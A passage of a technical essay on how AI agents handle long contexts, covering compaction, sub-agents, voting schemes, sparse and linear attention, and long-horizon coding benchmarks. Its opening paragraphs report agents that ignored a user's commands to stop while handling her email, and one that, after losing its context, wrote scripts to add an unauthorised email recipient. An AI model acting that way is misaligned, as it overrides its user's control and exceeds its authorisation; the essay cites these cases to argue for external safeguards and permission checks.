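Yue herself attributed the agent's behavior to compaction, but in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also says she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later commands to stop. A safeguard outside the model would have been more reliable. OpenDev, Bui's coding agent, can require a person's approval before a command runs,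 whatever remains in the model's context.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same kind of loss in controlled tests. Agents reliably obeyed a rule while it was visible and broke it more often after compaction. The effect was 8.3 times larger for a company's own policies than for basic safety norms, which models presumably also learn in training. Violations fell to zero when the harness copied the rule unchanged into every shortened history, which added about 47 tokens.

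A full reset can cause similar trouble. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report of 17 October about an agent that lost its context mid-task. The agent took up an unrelated, malicious task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an email, but never ran them. Zava advises harness developers to reload the task and its permissions before letting the agent use a tool again.

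### Sub-agents, folding and recursive calls

A harness can keep much of the clutter out of the main agent's context by giving part of a job to another copy of the model. In OpenDev, each of these sub-agents starts with an empty history, its own instructions and only the tools it needs. The main agent receives a short report, so a sub-agent can read 100,000 tokens of logs and add only 500 to the main context. However, the main agent doesn't get anything the report leaves out. The sub-agent also starts with only the information in its instructions, and in 2023 this limit led an agent to research the wrong student. Two agents may also read the same files, using tokens twice.

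Context folding keeps the work in one session. The agent marks the start of a subtask, works on it with the earlier history in view, and then replaces the subtask's steps with their result. Nothing has to be explained when the subtask starts, but the context still has to hold both the earlier history and the subtask. Developers have mostly trained models to fold their context. Busch and colleagues instead gave seven commercial models two tools for shortening their own history and one paragraph of guidance.

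The models used the tools very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 usually replaced the history with a summary after finishing a piece of work, three or four times per session. Sonnet 5.5 replaced it in one session out of three, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never did. Letting the model decide when to summarize therefore works only with some models.

In a recursive scheme, the harness stores the long input in a file outside the main model's window. The model writes a program that cuts the file into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the answers. For the migration's three million tokens of code, 100 calls could each read 30,000 tokens and return 300, leaving the main model with 30,000 tokens of findings. At $8 per million tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one pass over the code would cost $24. This scheme can find every database command, but it may miss a fault that arises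 only when two functions in different pieces interact.

Busch and colleagues also cite tests in which models managed their own context as an ordinary file. Current models did better with this method than with trained folding or Codex-style summaries, but a nine-billion-parameter model had trouble with it.

### One file of the migration

An engineer could combine most of these methods in the database migration. In a first session, the agent searches for the old library and also for fragments of database commands, which turns up the billing script. It writes a plan that lists every file and records the decisions, including that functions in the new layer return an empty value when a record is missing. The engineer corrects the plan. Each file then gets its own session. For the 31st file, it might go like this:

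1. The harness starts an empty session and loads the project's instructions, the plan and the file, about 10,000 tokens in all.
2. The agent finds the functions that call this file and opens two of them.
3. It edits the file and runs a type checker, which reports that one caller doesn't handle an empty value.
4. It corrects the caller and runs the tests. Eleven fail. A sub-agent reads the long output and reports that they all have one cause.
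5. The agent fixes the cause, and all the tests pass. It adds an entry to the log and saves the change in Git.
6. The session ends, and the next one starts from the updated files.

If every session makes 30 tool calls that add 2,000 tokens each, 40 sessions send the model about 36 million tokens, plus 12 million for the opening material. Doing the same work in a single session would send 1.4 billion, and the context would grow to 2.4 million tokens, which is more than the leading models' windows hold. But the plan has to contain every decision that matters later. If the agent hadn't recorded the rule about empty values, it might have invented a different one in session 31.

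### Compilers, tests and proof checkers

Starting a fresh session doesn't prevent wrong inferences. In software, ordinary programs can catch many of them, whereas the compounding-error argument of 2023 was based on the assumption that nothing would correct them.

A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker compares functions' declared inputs and results with how other code uses them, without running anything, so it can find a caller that mishandles a missing record even if that caller runs only once a year. It can't detect that a function returned the wrong customer's record, but a test can, by running the code on an example and comparing the result with the expected one. Tests cover only the examples someone thought of.

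Proof checkers give the strongest guarantees. In a language such as Lean, a programmer or a model writes a proof that a program meets a specification for every possible input, and a small, trusted checker verifies each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The specification can still be wrong. If it requires only that a function return a sorted list, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

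The arithmetic shows both the strength and the weakness of such checks. Suppose an agent gets an edit right with probability $p$, the tests accept every right edit and a share $m$ of the wrong ones, and the agent tries again until the tests pass. The chance that an accepted edit is wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,m}{p+(1-p)\,m}$$

If the model gets 90% of edits right ($p=0.9$) and the tests miss 5% of the wrong ones ($m=0.05$), 0.55% of accepted edits are wrong. The chance that 40 edits are all correct rises from 1.5% without tests to 80% with them. Weak tests are more misleading when the model is less accurate. If it gets only one edit in ten right, the same tests leave 31% of accepted edits wrong, because the agent makes an average of nine wrong attempts for every right one.

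The formula also assumes the tests are independent of the agent's misunderstanding. If the agent mistakes Greenwich times for local times when writing both the query and its test, the wrong query passes. Tests can also reject good work. In the science problems that Busch and colleagues used, models passed four steps only twice in 188 attempts, because the expected results depended on choices the instructions left open.

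### A million steps by voting

When no program can check a step, a harness can have the model do the step several times and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this method to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models of early 2025 started to fail at seven or eight disks.

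MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The context stays short, which avoids context rot, and contains no earlier mistakes, which avoids self-conditioning. The harness repeats the call until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes.

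Suppose there are only two possible answers, each vote is independent, and the model picks the right one with probability $p$. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. It contains some number $n$ of wrong votes and $n+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{n+k}(1-p)^n$. Swapping every right and wrong vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, with probability $p^n(1-p)^{n+k}$. The first is always $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, so

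$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At a step accuracy of 99%, each additional vote of lead makes an error 99 times less likely:

| Required lead | Error rate per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero | 2.04 |
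| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The run finished without an error. The model's error rate per step was closer to one in a thousand, and at that rate the formula predicts about one wrong step in a billion after voting. They chose the model by estimated cost. Some reasoning models made fewer mistakes per step, but any of the other commercial models they compared would have cost thousands of dollars more.

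The votes have to be on small steps. A model with 99% accuracy per move would almost never get all 1,000 moves right if asked for them at once, so the correct answer would hardly ever win a vote on the full sequence.

The harness also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Errors were still not fully independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting, which would be practically impossible if every vote had the same small chance of being wrong.

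Engineering work seldom meets the conditions for this method. It must be possible to divide the task into small steps in advance and to describe briefly everything each step depends on. Nobody can list the migration's steps before the agent has explored the code. Voting also requires matching answers, but ten competent versions of a function may all be written differently. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide which answers are equivalent, but this would add another source of error.

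Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three lowers its chance of being right to 23%. GPT-5 consistently failed about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, and voting among its attempts would not have solved those. A harness could still use votes for small, well-defined parts of a migration, such as classifying each database command as a read or a write.

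### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

In March 2026, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé) tested whether short contexts alone explain why splitting a task helps. In one condition, a model took as many steps as it could, then restarted with only the current position. In another, each step was a separate call. Both limited context growth, but separate calls generally gave better results on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles.

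Pushkin and Abbé also found steps where separate calls fail. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare at every step. In Checker Jumping, most steps were nearly perfect, but a few went wrong more than half the time, usually because the model wrote one piece too few or too many when a move extended a long row of identical pieces. More votes on those steps only confirmed the wrong answer. Different models had different hard steps, so a mixed group of models might do better, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

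The harness first collects several separate answers and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight steps from the current position and also from the one before. The harness then settles the disputed step by a vote over what these longer runs predict for it. Starting a few steps earlier can help a great deal. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier and every time when it started two steps earlier.

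The table gives success rates on Checker Jumping:

| Model | Pieces per side | Separate steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

LEAD isn't always better than ordinary voting. With Qwen3-235B and 14 pieces per side, LEAD solved 84% of puzzles, while voting solved all of them. LEAD also uses many tokens. With 17 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million tokens on 323 moves, or 135,000 per move, to solve a puzzle that a short program solves immediately. The useful finding for engineers is that a model needs enough surrounding context to detect a mistake, so breaking work into smaller steps isn't always safer.

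### How much of the progress belongs to the harness

Running the same model in several harnesses separates the harness's effect from the model's. Busch and colleagues compared harnesses on identical sessions of 35 to 212 turns, which mixed programming tasks with facts and rules that the agent had to remember. With Claude Opus 5.5, their own harness solved about as many tasks as Claude Code, but it cost 34% less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token limit and 49% less than Claude Code with its default settings. With GPT-6.1 Sol, their harness cost more than Codex. In the longest session, Sol's lengthy summaries raised the cost to $26.29, compared with $12.14 in Codex.

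Success differed much less. The harnesses kept every planted fact except one, and for a given model they usually solved about the same number of tasks. On the hardest sessions, though, two other harnesses running Sol scored about 25% higher than Codex. Busch and colleagues ran only three sessions of most kinds, so small differences in success may be chance. They also cite another comparison, in which changing the harness altered the tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40 but the success rate by at most eight points.

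With context management switched off, contexts in the ordinary sessions grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, but most models scored about as well as when they managed their own history. At these lengths, compaction mainly saved money. On the hardest sessions, Opus and Sol did somewhat better with compaction, while Fable 5.1 did worse.

A poor harness can still make a good model fail, as gpt-oss-120b did without its earlier reasoning. Letting models run code and read the errors, rather than write fixes without testing them, also made a large difference after 2023. But competent harnesses now give similar success rates, so they can't explain most of the growth in time horizons from under an hour in early 2025 to about a working week. Most of that growth probably came from the models, including their training in how to use a harness, though work longer than the context window still depends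 on the harness.

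## Changing the architecture: sparse, linear and recurrent designs

Compaction, notes and sub-agents keep a model's input short without changing the model. Researchers have also tried to change the attention step itself. Some designs read only part of the text, some replace the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size, and others run the same layers several times. The table gives the approximate work and storage for a text of $n$ tokens, per layer:

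| Design | Work for the whole text | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | $n^2/2$ comparisons | $n$ keys and values |
| Sliding window of $w$ tokens | $nw$ | $w$ |
| Selection of $k$ tokens | $nk$, plus a cheaper scan of up to $n^2/2$ | $n$ |
| Linear attention, state-space model | $n$ updates | fixed |
| Hybrid with one full layer in four | $n^2/8$ on average | $n/4$ on average |
| Same layers run $R$ times | $Rn^2/2$ | up to $Rn$ |

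### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to a chosen subset of the earlier ones. The simplest version is a sliding window over the most recent tokens. With a window of 4,096, processing a million tokens takes about four billion comparisons instead of 500 billion, but when the model generates a function call, a layer can't attend to a definition 400,000 tokens back.

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined a window with two other ways of reading. A small network compresses each block of earlier tokens into a single key and value, which gives the model a coarse view of the whole text. The scores of these compressed keys also show which blocks matter most for the current query, and the model reads the best ones in full. It then adds up the results of the three branches, using weights that depend on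 the current token:

$$o_t=\sum_{c}g_t^c\,\text{Attn}(q_t,K_t^c,V_t^c),\qquad c\in\{\text{compressed},\text{selected},\text{window}\}$$

Suppose the model stores one summary for every 16 tokens, selects 16 blocks of 64 tokens and uses a window of 512 tokens. At position 65,536 it then reads 4,096 + 1,024 + 512 = 5,632 entries, about a twelfth as many as with full attention. The number of summaries still grows with the text, so total computation remains quadratic in the text's length, but it is much smaller than with full attention.

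Yuan and colleagues selected whole blocks because graphics chips read neighbouring memory much faster than scattered entries. They also trained the model with sparse attention from the start. They note that in a model trained with full attention, the top 20% of tokens may cover only 70% of the attention, so adding sparsity afterwards removes attention the model relies on.

Two models with 27 billion weights, one with sparse attention and one with full attention, were each trained on 260 billion tokens. The sparse model did as well or better on average in general tests, long-context tests and reasoning. After further training on worked solutions, it solved 14.6% of AIME problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and the full-attention model solved 9.2%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the higher score is weak evidence that sparsity helped, though it is good evidence that sparsity did no great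 harm.

The whole model speeds up by less than the reduction in tokens read suggests. Yuan and colleagues estimate that attention takes 70% to 80% of the time needed to write a token after 64,000 others. If attention takes 75% of that time and becomes twelve times as fast, the whole model becomes only 3.2 times as fast. Choosing which tokens to read also takes time. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) reports that, on an Nvidia H100 chip with 128,000 tokens of context, reading one token in 100 made the attention step 4.17 times as fast, while reading every other token saved no time.

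DeepSeek added a simpler form of selection to its main models with V3.2 in 2025. A small network called an indexer, which needs little compute, scores every earlier token, and the attention step reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half. The change left long reasoning largely intact. The experimental version scored 89.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 88.4% for its full-attention predecessor, and 83.6% compared with 86.1% on HMMT, another mathematics contest.

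Selection also reduces softmax dilution. When the softmax covers 512 tokens instead of a million, the score gap needed to give one token 90% of the weight falls from 16.0 to 8.4. But the indexer now has to distinguish the right token from its near-copies, and that layer can't attend to any token the indexer leaves out.

### Memories of fixed size

Linear attention removes the softmax. Without it, the model can rearrange the sum over earlier tokens:

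$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i=S_tq_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$$

The table of numbers $S_t$ stays the same size however long the text is. For each new token, the model adds one key and value to the table and can then discard them.

State-space models arrive at nearly the same place from the mathematics of physical systems, where a "state" holds everything about the past that matters for the future. In language models, as *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) explains, the state is a compressed representation of the tokens so far. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023. Its update is

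$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $h_t$ the state. In earlier models of this kind $A$ and $B$ were the same for every token. In Mamba they depend on the token, so the model can keep its state when it reads filler and overwrite it when something important comes. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with three billion weights matched transformers of twice the size and generated text five times as fast.

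A fixed-size memory must eventually lose detail as the text grows, because $M$ bits can distinguish at most $2^M$ different texts. At current lengths, though, raw capacity is sufficient. A table of 128 × 128 numbers with 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits, so a model with 1,000 such tables can hold about 262 million bits. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 take only 17 million bits.

The practical problem is interference. Suppose all keys have length one, and the model looks up the value it stored with key $k_j$:

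$$S\,k_j=v_j+\sum_{i\ne j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The result is exact only if the other keys are at right angles to $k_j$, and in 128 dimensions at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another. For random keys and values, the unwanted part after $n$ entries is about $\sqrt{n/128}$ times as large as the value, so it is about as large as the value after 128 entries and ten times as large after 12,800.

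A model with a fixed-size memory also has to select what to keep before the question appears. In the database migration, a comment near the start gives all times in Greenwich time. A model with full attention keeps the comment's keys and values and can use them when it writes a query about times. A model with a fixed-size memory has to retain that fact through hundreds of thousands of tokens that give no sign it will matter.

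In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Samy Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers were far better than state-space models at copying text and at looking up a number in a phone book given in the prompt. An engineer's agent constantly needs this kind of exact recall, when it repeats a file path or a function name character by character.

A better writing rule reduces the interference. With the delta rule, the model first looks up what it has already stored under the new key and then writes only the difference:

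$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

If $\beta_t=1$, the new value completely replaces the old one, so when a variable changes from 5 to 7, the memory contains 7 instead of a mixture of both. Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention, the linear part of its Kimi Linear model, uses this rule and also sets a separate fading rate for each part of the memory.

### Tracking a changing state

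Common state-space models, such as Mamba and its predecessor S4, update a memory token by token. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal, 2024) shows that this gives them no advantage over transformers in tracking something that changes, such as the order of five objects through a series of swaps. In one pass, Mamba and S4 can only solve problems in TC0, like a transformer, so they face the same conjectured limit on this task. In experiments, they needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a traditional recurrent network needed only one.

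The reason is that Mamba's $A_t$ multiplies each entry of the state by its own number. Such multiplications give the same product in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

The delta rule can do better, though only with a change to the usual settings. Ignoring the new value, one update multiplies the memory by $I-\beta kk^{\top}$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. Take a key with $1/\sqrt2$ in one position, $-1/\sqrt2$ in another and zeros elsewhere. On those two positions the update is

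$$\beta=1:\ \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \beta=2:\ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\beta=1$, the model averages the two entries and can no longer tell the objects apart, whereas with $\beta=2$ it swaps them exactly. Developers had usually kept $\beta$ between 0 and 1 until Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed allowing values up to 2 in late 2024. Later designs make several such updates per token, because rearranging five objects can take four swaps. *Complex KDA* (September 2026) aims to extend what Kimi Delta Attention can express.

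The gain for engineering work could be small, because the limit applies only to a single pass and agents write out their steps.

### Hybrids, and MiniMax's return to full attention

A hybrid model keeps a few layers of full attention for exact recall and uses layers that need less memory and computation for the rest. Iris Axon Lab (2026), in a guide to recent designs, describes Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as using three linear layers for every full one. Only a quarter of the layers then store keys and values for every token, which cuts the cache by 75%. With such a design, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 125 gigabytes of cache instead of 500 for a million tokens.

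Kimi Linear has 48 billion weights and uses three billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI reported in October 2025 that the model generated text up to six times as fast as a full-attention model with a million tokens of context. It also reported that Kimi Linear outperformed the full-attention model on short and long inputs and in reinforcement learning. The company was testing its own design, but it gave both models the same training.

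In the same month, another Chinese company, MiniMax, explained why it had instead moved from hybrid to full attention. Its M1 model (MiniMax, 2025), which has 456 billion weights and a window of a million tokens, combines linear and full attention. Its successor, M2, uses full attention in all 62 layers and has a window of 196,608 tokens, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

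*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Haohai Sun, M2's head of pretraining, explains why MiniMax chose full attention. The company's earlier hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale they had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", where the answer to one lookup leads to the next. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses it missed.

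Sun also described practical obstacles to linear attention. In theory, it takes less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but it is more sensitive to rounding, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. The software for reusing computation between requests was also immature for linear attention. Sun thought these problems were solvable.

MiniMax had also tried converting some of M2's full attention to sliding windows partway through training. Quality fell noticeably as the context grew, which Sun called unacceptable for agents. The team thought this happened because attention heads specialised in finding earlier text form early in training and hardly change afterwards. This fits Yuan and colleagues' argument for training with sparse attention from the start, and it means the trial provides little evidence about models trained that way.

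Sun published no scores for the reasoning deficits, so outsiders can't judge their size, and M1's linear layers used an older method than Kimi's. Sun's account is still hard to dismiss, because MiniMax had strong commercial reasons to prefer the cheaper design but gave it up over reasoning quality. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025) asked whether MiniMax had just killed efficient attention. His own team was betting on hybrids, and he updated the post a day later because Kimi Linear had come out.

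MiniMax soon moved away from full attention. By May 2026 it had announced a sparse design for its next model, M3, with responses 15.6 times as fast, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

### The open models of 2026

| Model | Year | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | linear and full layers |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | learned selection of tokens |
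| Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next | 2025 | three linear layers for each full one |
| MiniMax M2 | 2025 | full in every layer |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | sparse from training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | compression, selection and a sliding window |
| MiniMax M3 | 2026 | sparse |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash goes furthest in combining these methods. *LeanSparse* (November 2026), a paper on running such models with less memory, describes two kinds of layer that alternate. One compresses the history and uses an indexer to select from it, while the other compresses the history much more heavily. Both also read the most recent tokens through a sliding window.

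*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that, of 41 layers that can reach the whole text, 21 select 512 entries each and 20 read a version in which one entry stands for 128 tokens. With a million tokens of context, those 20 layers read about 7,800 entries each. All 41 layers together read roughly 167,000 entries, compared with 41 million under full attention. This total excludes the indexer's scan, and the stored history still grows with the text. *LeanSparse* therefore keeps only the indexer's keys on the graphics chip and moves the attention keys and values to the computer's ordinary memory.

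This is a large saving, but there is much less evidence that such designs also help models draw better conclusions from long inputs. In the most favourable comparisons, those for Native Sparse Attention and Kimi Linear, the more efficient model equalled or somewhat outperformed full attention. Neither comparison shows where the gain came from, and MiniMax's experience shows that a hybrid can match full attention on ordinary tests and still reason worse.

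*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* suggests that the indexer could be improved on. In its method, the model states in writing which parts of its context it needs, which requires no new layers or larger window. DeepSeek's V4-Flash answered 79.1% of the test questions correctly as released, and 82.1% and 84.9% with two versions of the method.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the attention designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much a change of architecture contributed to the better scores on very long inputs in 2026.

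### Looped models and models that learn while reading

A looped or recurrent-depth transformer runs the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights and eight layers. The middle four layers form the loop, so 32 passes give 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. More passes improved its answers on reasoning tests, up to the computation used by a model with about 50 billion weights.

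Looping addresses multi-step inference more directly than sparse or linear attention does. For example, a model that combines swaps in pairs can run more passes for longer lists. But looping adds no new facts, and it needs more memory for long inputs because each pass produces its own keys and values. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) proposes sharing them between passes. Written reasoning already provides extra sequential computation, and the results of one 3.5-billion-weight model don't show whether looping would add much to it.

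Test-time training makes the memory itself a small model whose weights change as it reads. For each token, the memory $S$ tries to predict the value $v$ from the key $k$, and its error is $\tfrac12\lVert Sk-v\rVert^2$. One step of ordinary training at learning rate $\beta$ gives

$$S\leftarrow S-\beta\,(Sk-v)\,k^{\top}$$

This is exactly the delta rule, so Kimi's linear layers already do a simple form of test-time training. More ambitious versions use a small neural network as the memory. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) tested both kinds in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Both kept getting better at predicting text as the context grew, while Mamba stopped improving at about 16,000 tokens. But their memory has a fixed size, so they too must eventually lose details. Better prediction on average also doesn't mean that a model can repeat a particular file path exactly.

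### Is quadratic cost unavoidable?

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves, under an assumption, that self-attention needs time quadratic in the length of the input. The proof starts from the orthogonal vectors problem, which is deciding whether two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never has a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about $n^2$ steps, and no known method is much faster when the vectors are long enough.

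They first turn this into an equivalent question, whether any pair $a$, $b$ has a product $a\cdot b$ of at least $t$. In the simplest version of the proof, without the softmax's division, one list supplies the queries and the other the keys, and the attention step computes for each query

$$Y=\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{C\,a\cdot b_j},\qquad C=2\ln n$$

If every product is $t-1$ or less, $Y$ is at most $n\,e^{C(t-1)}=e^{Ct}/n$. If one product reaches $t$, $Y$ is at least $e^{Ct}$, which is $n$ times as large. Even a rough estimate of $Y$ therefore shows whether any product reaches $t$. An algorithm that computed attention in much less than $n^2$ time would solve the vector problem just as fast.

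A year later, Alman and Song found in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that the time attention takes depends on how large the entries are. For vectors whose length grows with $\log n$, attention takes almost linear time if all entries are well below $\sqrt{\log n}$, because a short polynomial can then replace the exponential and turn the huge table of weights into a product of two thin ones. Once entries reach that size, attention takes quadratic time, again under an assumption. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that real models rarely have entries small enough for the faster method.

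Both proofs named the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) as their assumption. It states that no algorithm for k-SAT, the problem of satisfying a set of logical clauses with at most $k$ terms each, is substantially faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments once $k$ is large. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Their algorithms need

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for every fixed $k$, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain.

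The lower bounds on attention survive, but with less support. SETH implied that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard, and that hardness implied the quadratic cost. Huang and Chen (2026) point out in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that the second step doesn't use SETH, so one can assume the hardness of orthogonal vectors directly. This hardness conjecture is still open, according to Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), and the new k-SAT algorithms aren't known to refute it. Chukhin also proved a version of it without any assumptions, but only for circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates.

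The conjecture has lost its main support but still has some. The usual argument represents every assignment of half the variables as a vector with one position per clause, so $n$ variables give $2^{n/2}$ vectors per list. A faster vector algorithm would then solve satisfiability with clauses of any length in far fewer than $2^n$ steps. Brunner and colleagues note that this problem may still require about $2^n$ steps. However, the conjecture that 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) takes quadratic time was disproved in the same month, after researchers had been similarly confident in it for decades.

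A refutation might make little difference in practice. The first algorithm to break the 3SUM conjecture takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps, which for a million numbers is about 1% less than $n^2$. Huang and Chen's own result is similar. They prove that for vectors of any fixed length $d$, attention takes about

$$n^{2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)}$$

steps, up to factors that grow slowly with $n$. That is close to $n$ for $d=2$ or 3. For $d=128$, a common size in language models, the exponent is 1.97, and the saving at a million tokens is at most a factor of 1.5 before those hidden factors, which could easily outweigh it.

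These proofs don't rule out language models that run in less than quadratic time. They cover algorithms that reproduce full attention accurately on every possible input, and sparse and linear models compute something else. But if the conjecture is true, any model that processes a text in much less than quadratic time must fail on some inputs where the answer depends on comparing every pair of items. Engineers sometimes face such tasks, for example when checking 10,000 functions against each other for conflicting names. That involves about 50 million pairs, which an agent can write a short program to compare in seconds.

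## Whole projects and everyday engineering work

Comparing 10,000 function names is a small, exact task inside a much vaguer job. Until 2026, most tests of coding agents also used small, exact tasks, such as fixing one bug. That year, researchers began testing agents on whole programs, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents finished the work that company employees gave them. Agents did far better on some of this work than on the rest, and the differences help identify what goes wrong.

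### Rebuilding a program without its source code

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, tests how large a program a model can build alone. The agent gets documentation, some example inputs and an existing command-line program that it can run but not read. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced the full version in June, the hardest of the benchmark's 25 programs would take an engineer weeks to months.

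Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third stay hidden from the agent so that it can't pass them all by storing the expected outputs in a table. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The agent has no internet access, and the harness uses compaction in long attempts.

Claude Opus 4.7 came very close to solving gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, roughly 6 to 50 times as many working hours, though nobody timed an engineer. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command. Gotree therefore counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, but an engineer would probably call it finished.

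At a step accuracy of 99%, the horizon is 69 steps. A 14-hour attempt almost certainly has far more steps than that, so the agent must have made very few harmful errors or repaired most of them.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run in the title was a single attempt at one of the largest tasks and cost $2,600. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The current leaderboard drops the small programs and gives each attempt ten billion tokens and seven days, so its scores aren't comparable with the 56%.

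The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen some of their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code. Models rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others where there were signs of it, so memorisation can't explain all the successes, though it may have helped.

MirrorCode also gives an agent the original program, which supplies the right answer for any input. Engineers rarely have such a reference. In the database migration, the old database layer could serve the same purpose for existing behaviour, but it doesn't show how the new layer should handle a situation that the old one handled badly. The program in the migration is also about 19 times as long as gotree, whose source would take up only some 160,000 tokens.

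### Twenty projects with a time limit

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose 20 projects for *SWE-Marathon* that they estimate would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to port Kubernetes, a large system for running software on many machines, to another programming language. Others are to write a C compiler or build a working copy of the chat service Slack. For some projects, a second agent also operates the product's interface as a user would, and the attempt must pass both this check and the tests.

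The test covered 13 combinations of model and harness, each with five attempts per project, for a total of 1,300 attempts. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every combination passed fewer than 30% of its attempts. The agents had between two and ten hours, depending on the project, but weren't told the limit, so they couldn't plan their time. These conditions make the test stricter than MirrorCode.

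An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens. The models wrote about 0.5% of all the tokens, and most of the rest was history that the harness resent.

Several findings connect long histories with failure:

- Among attempts at the same project, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.
- With one open-source harness, Terminus 2, none of the 71 attempts that involved compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others.
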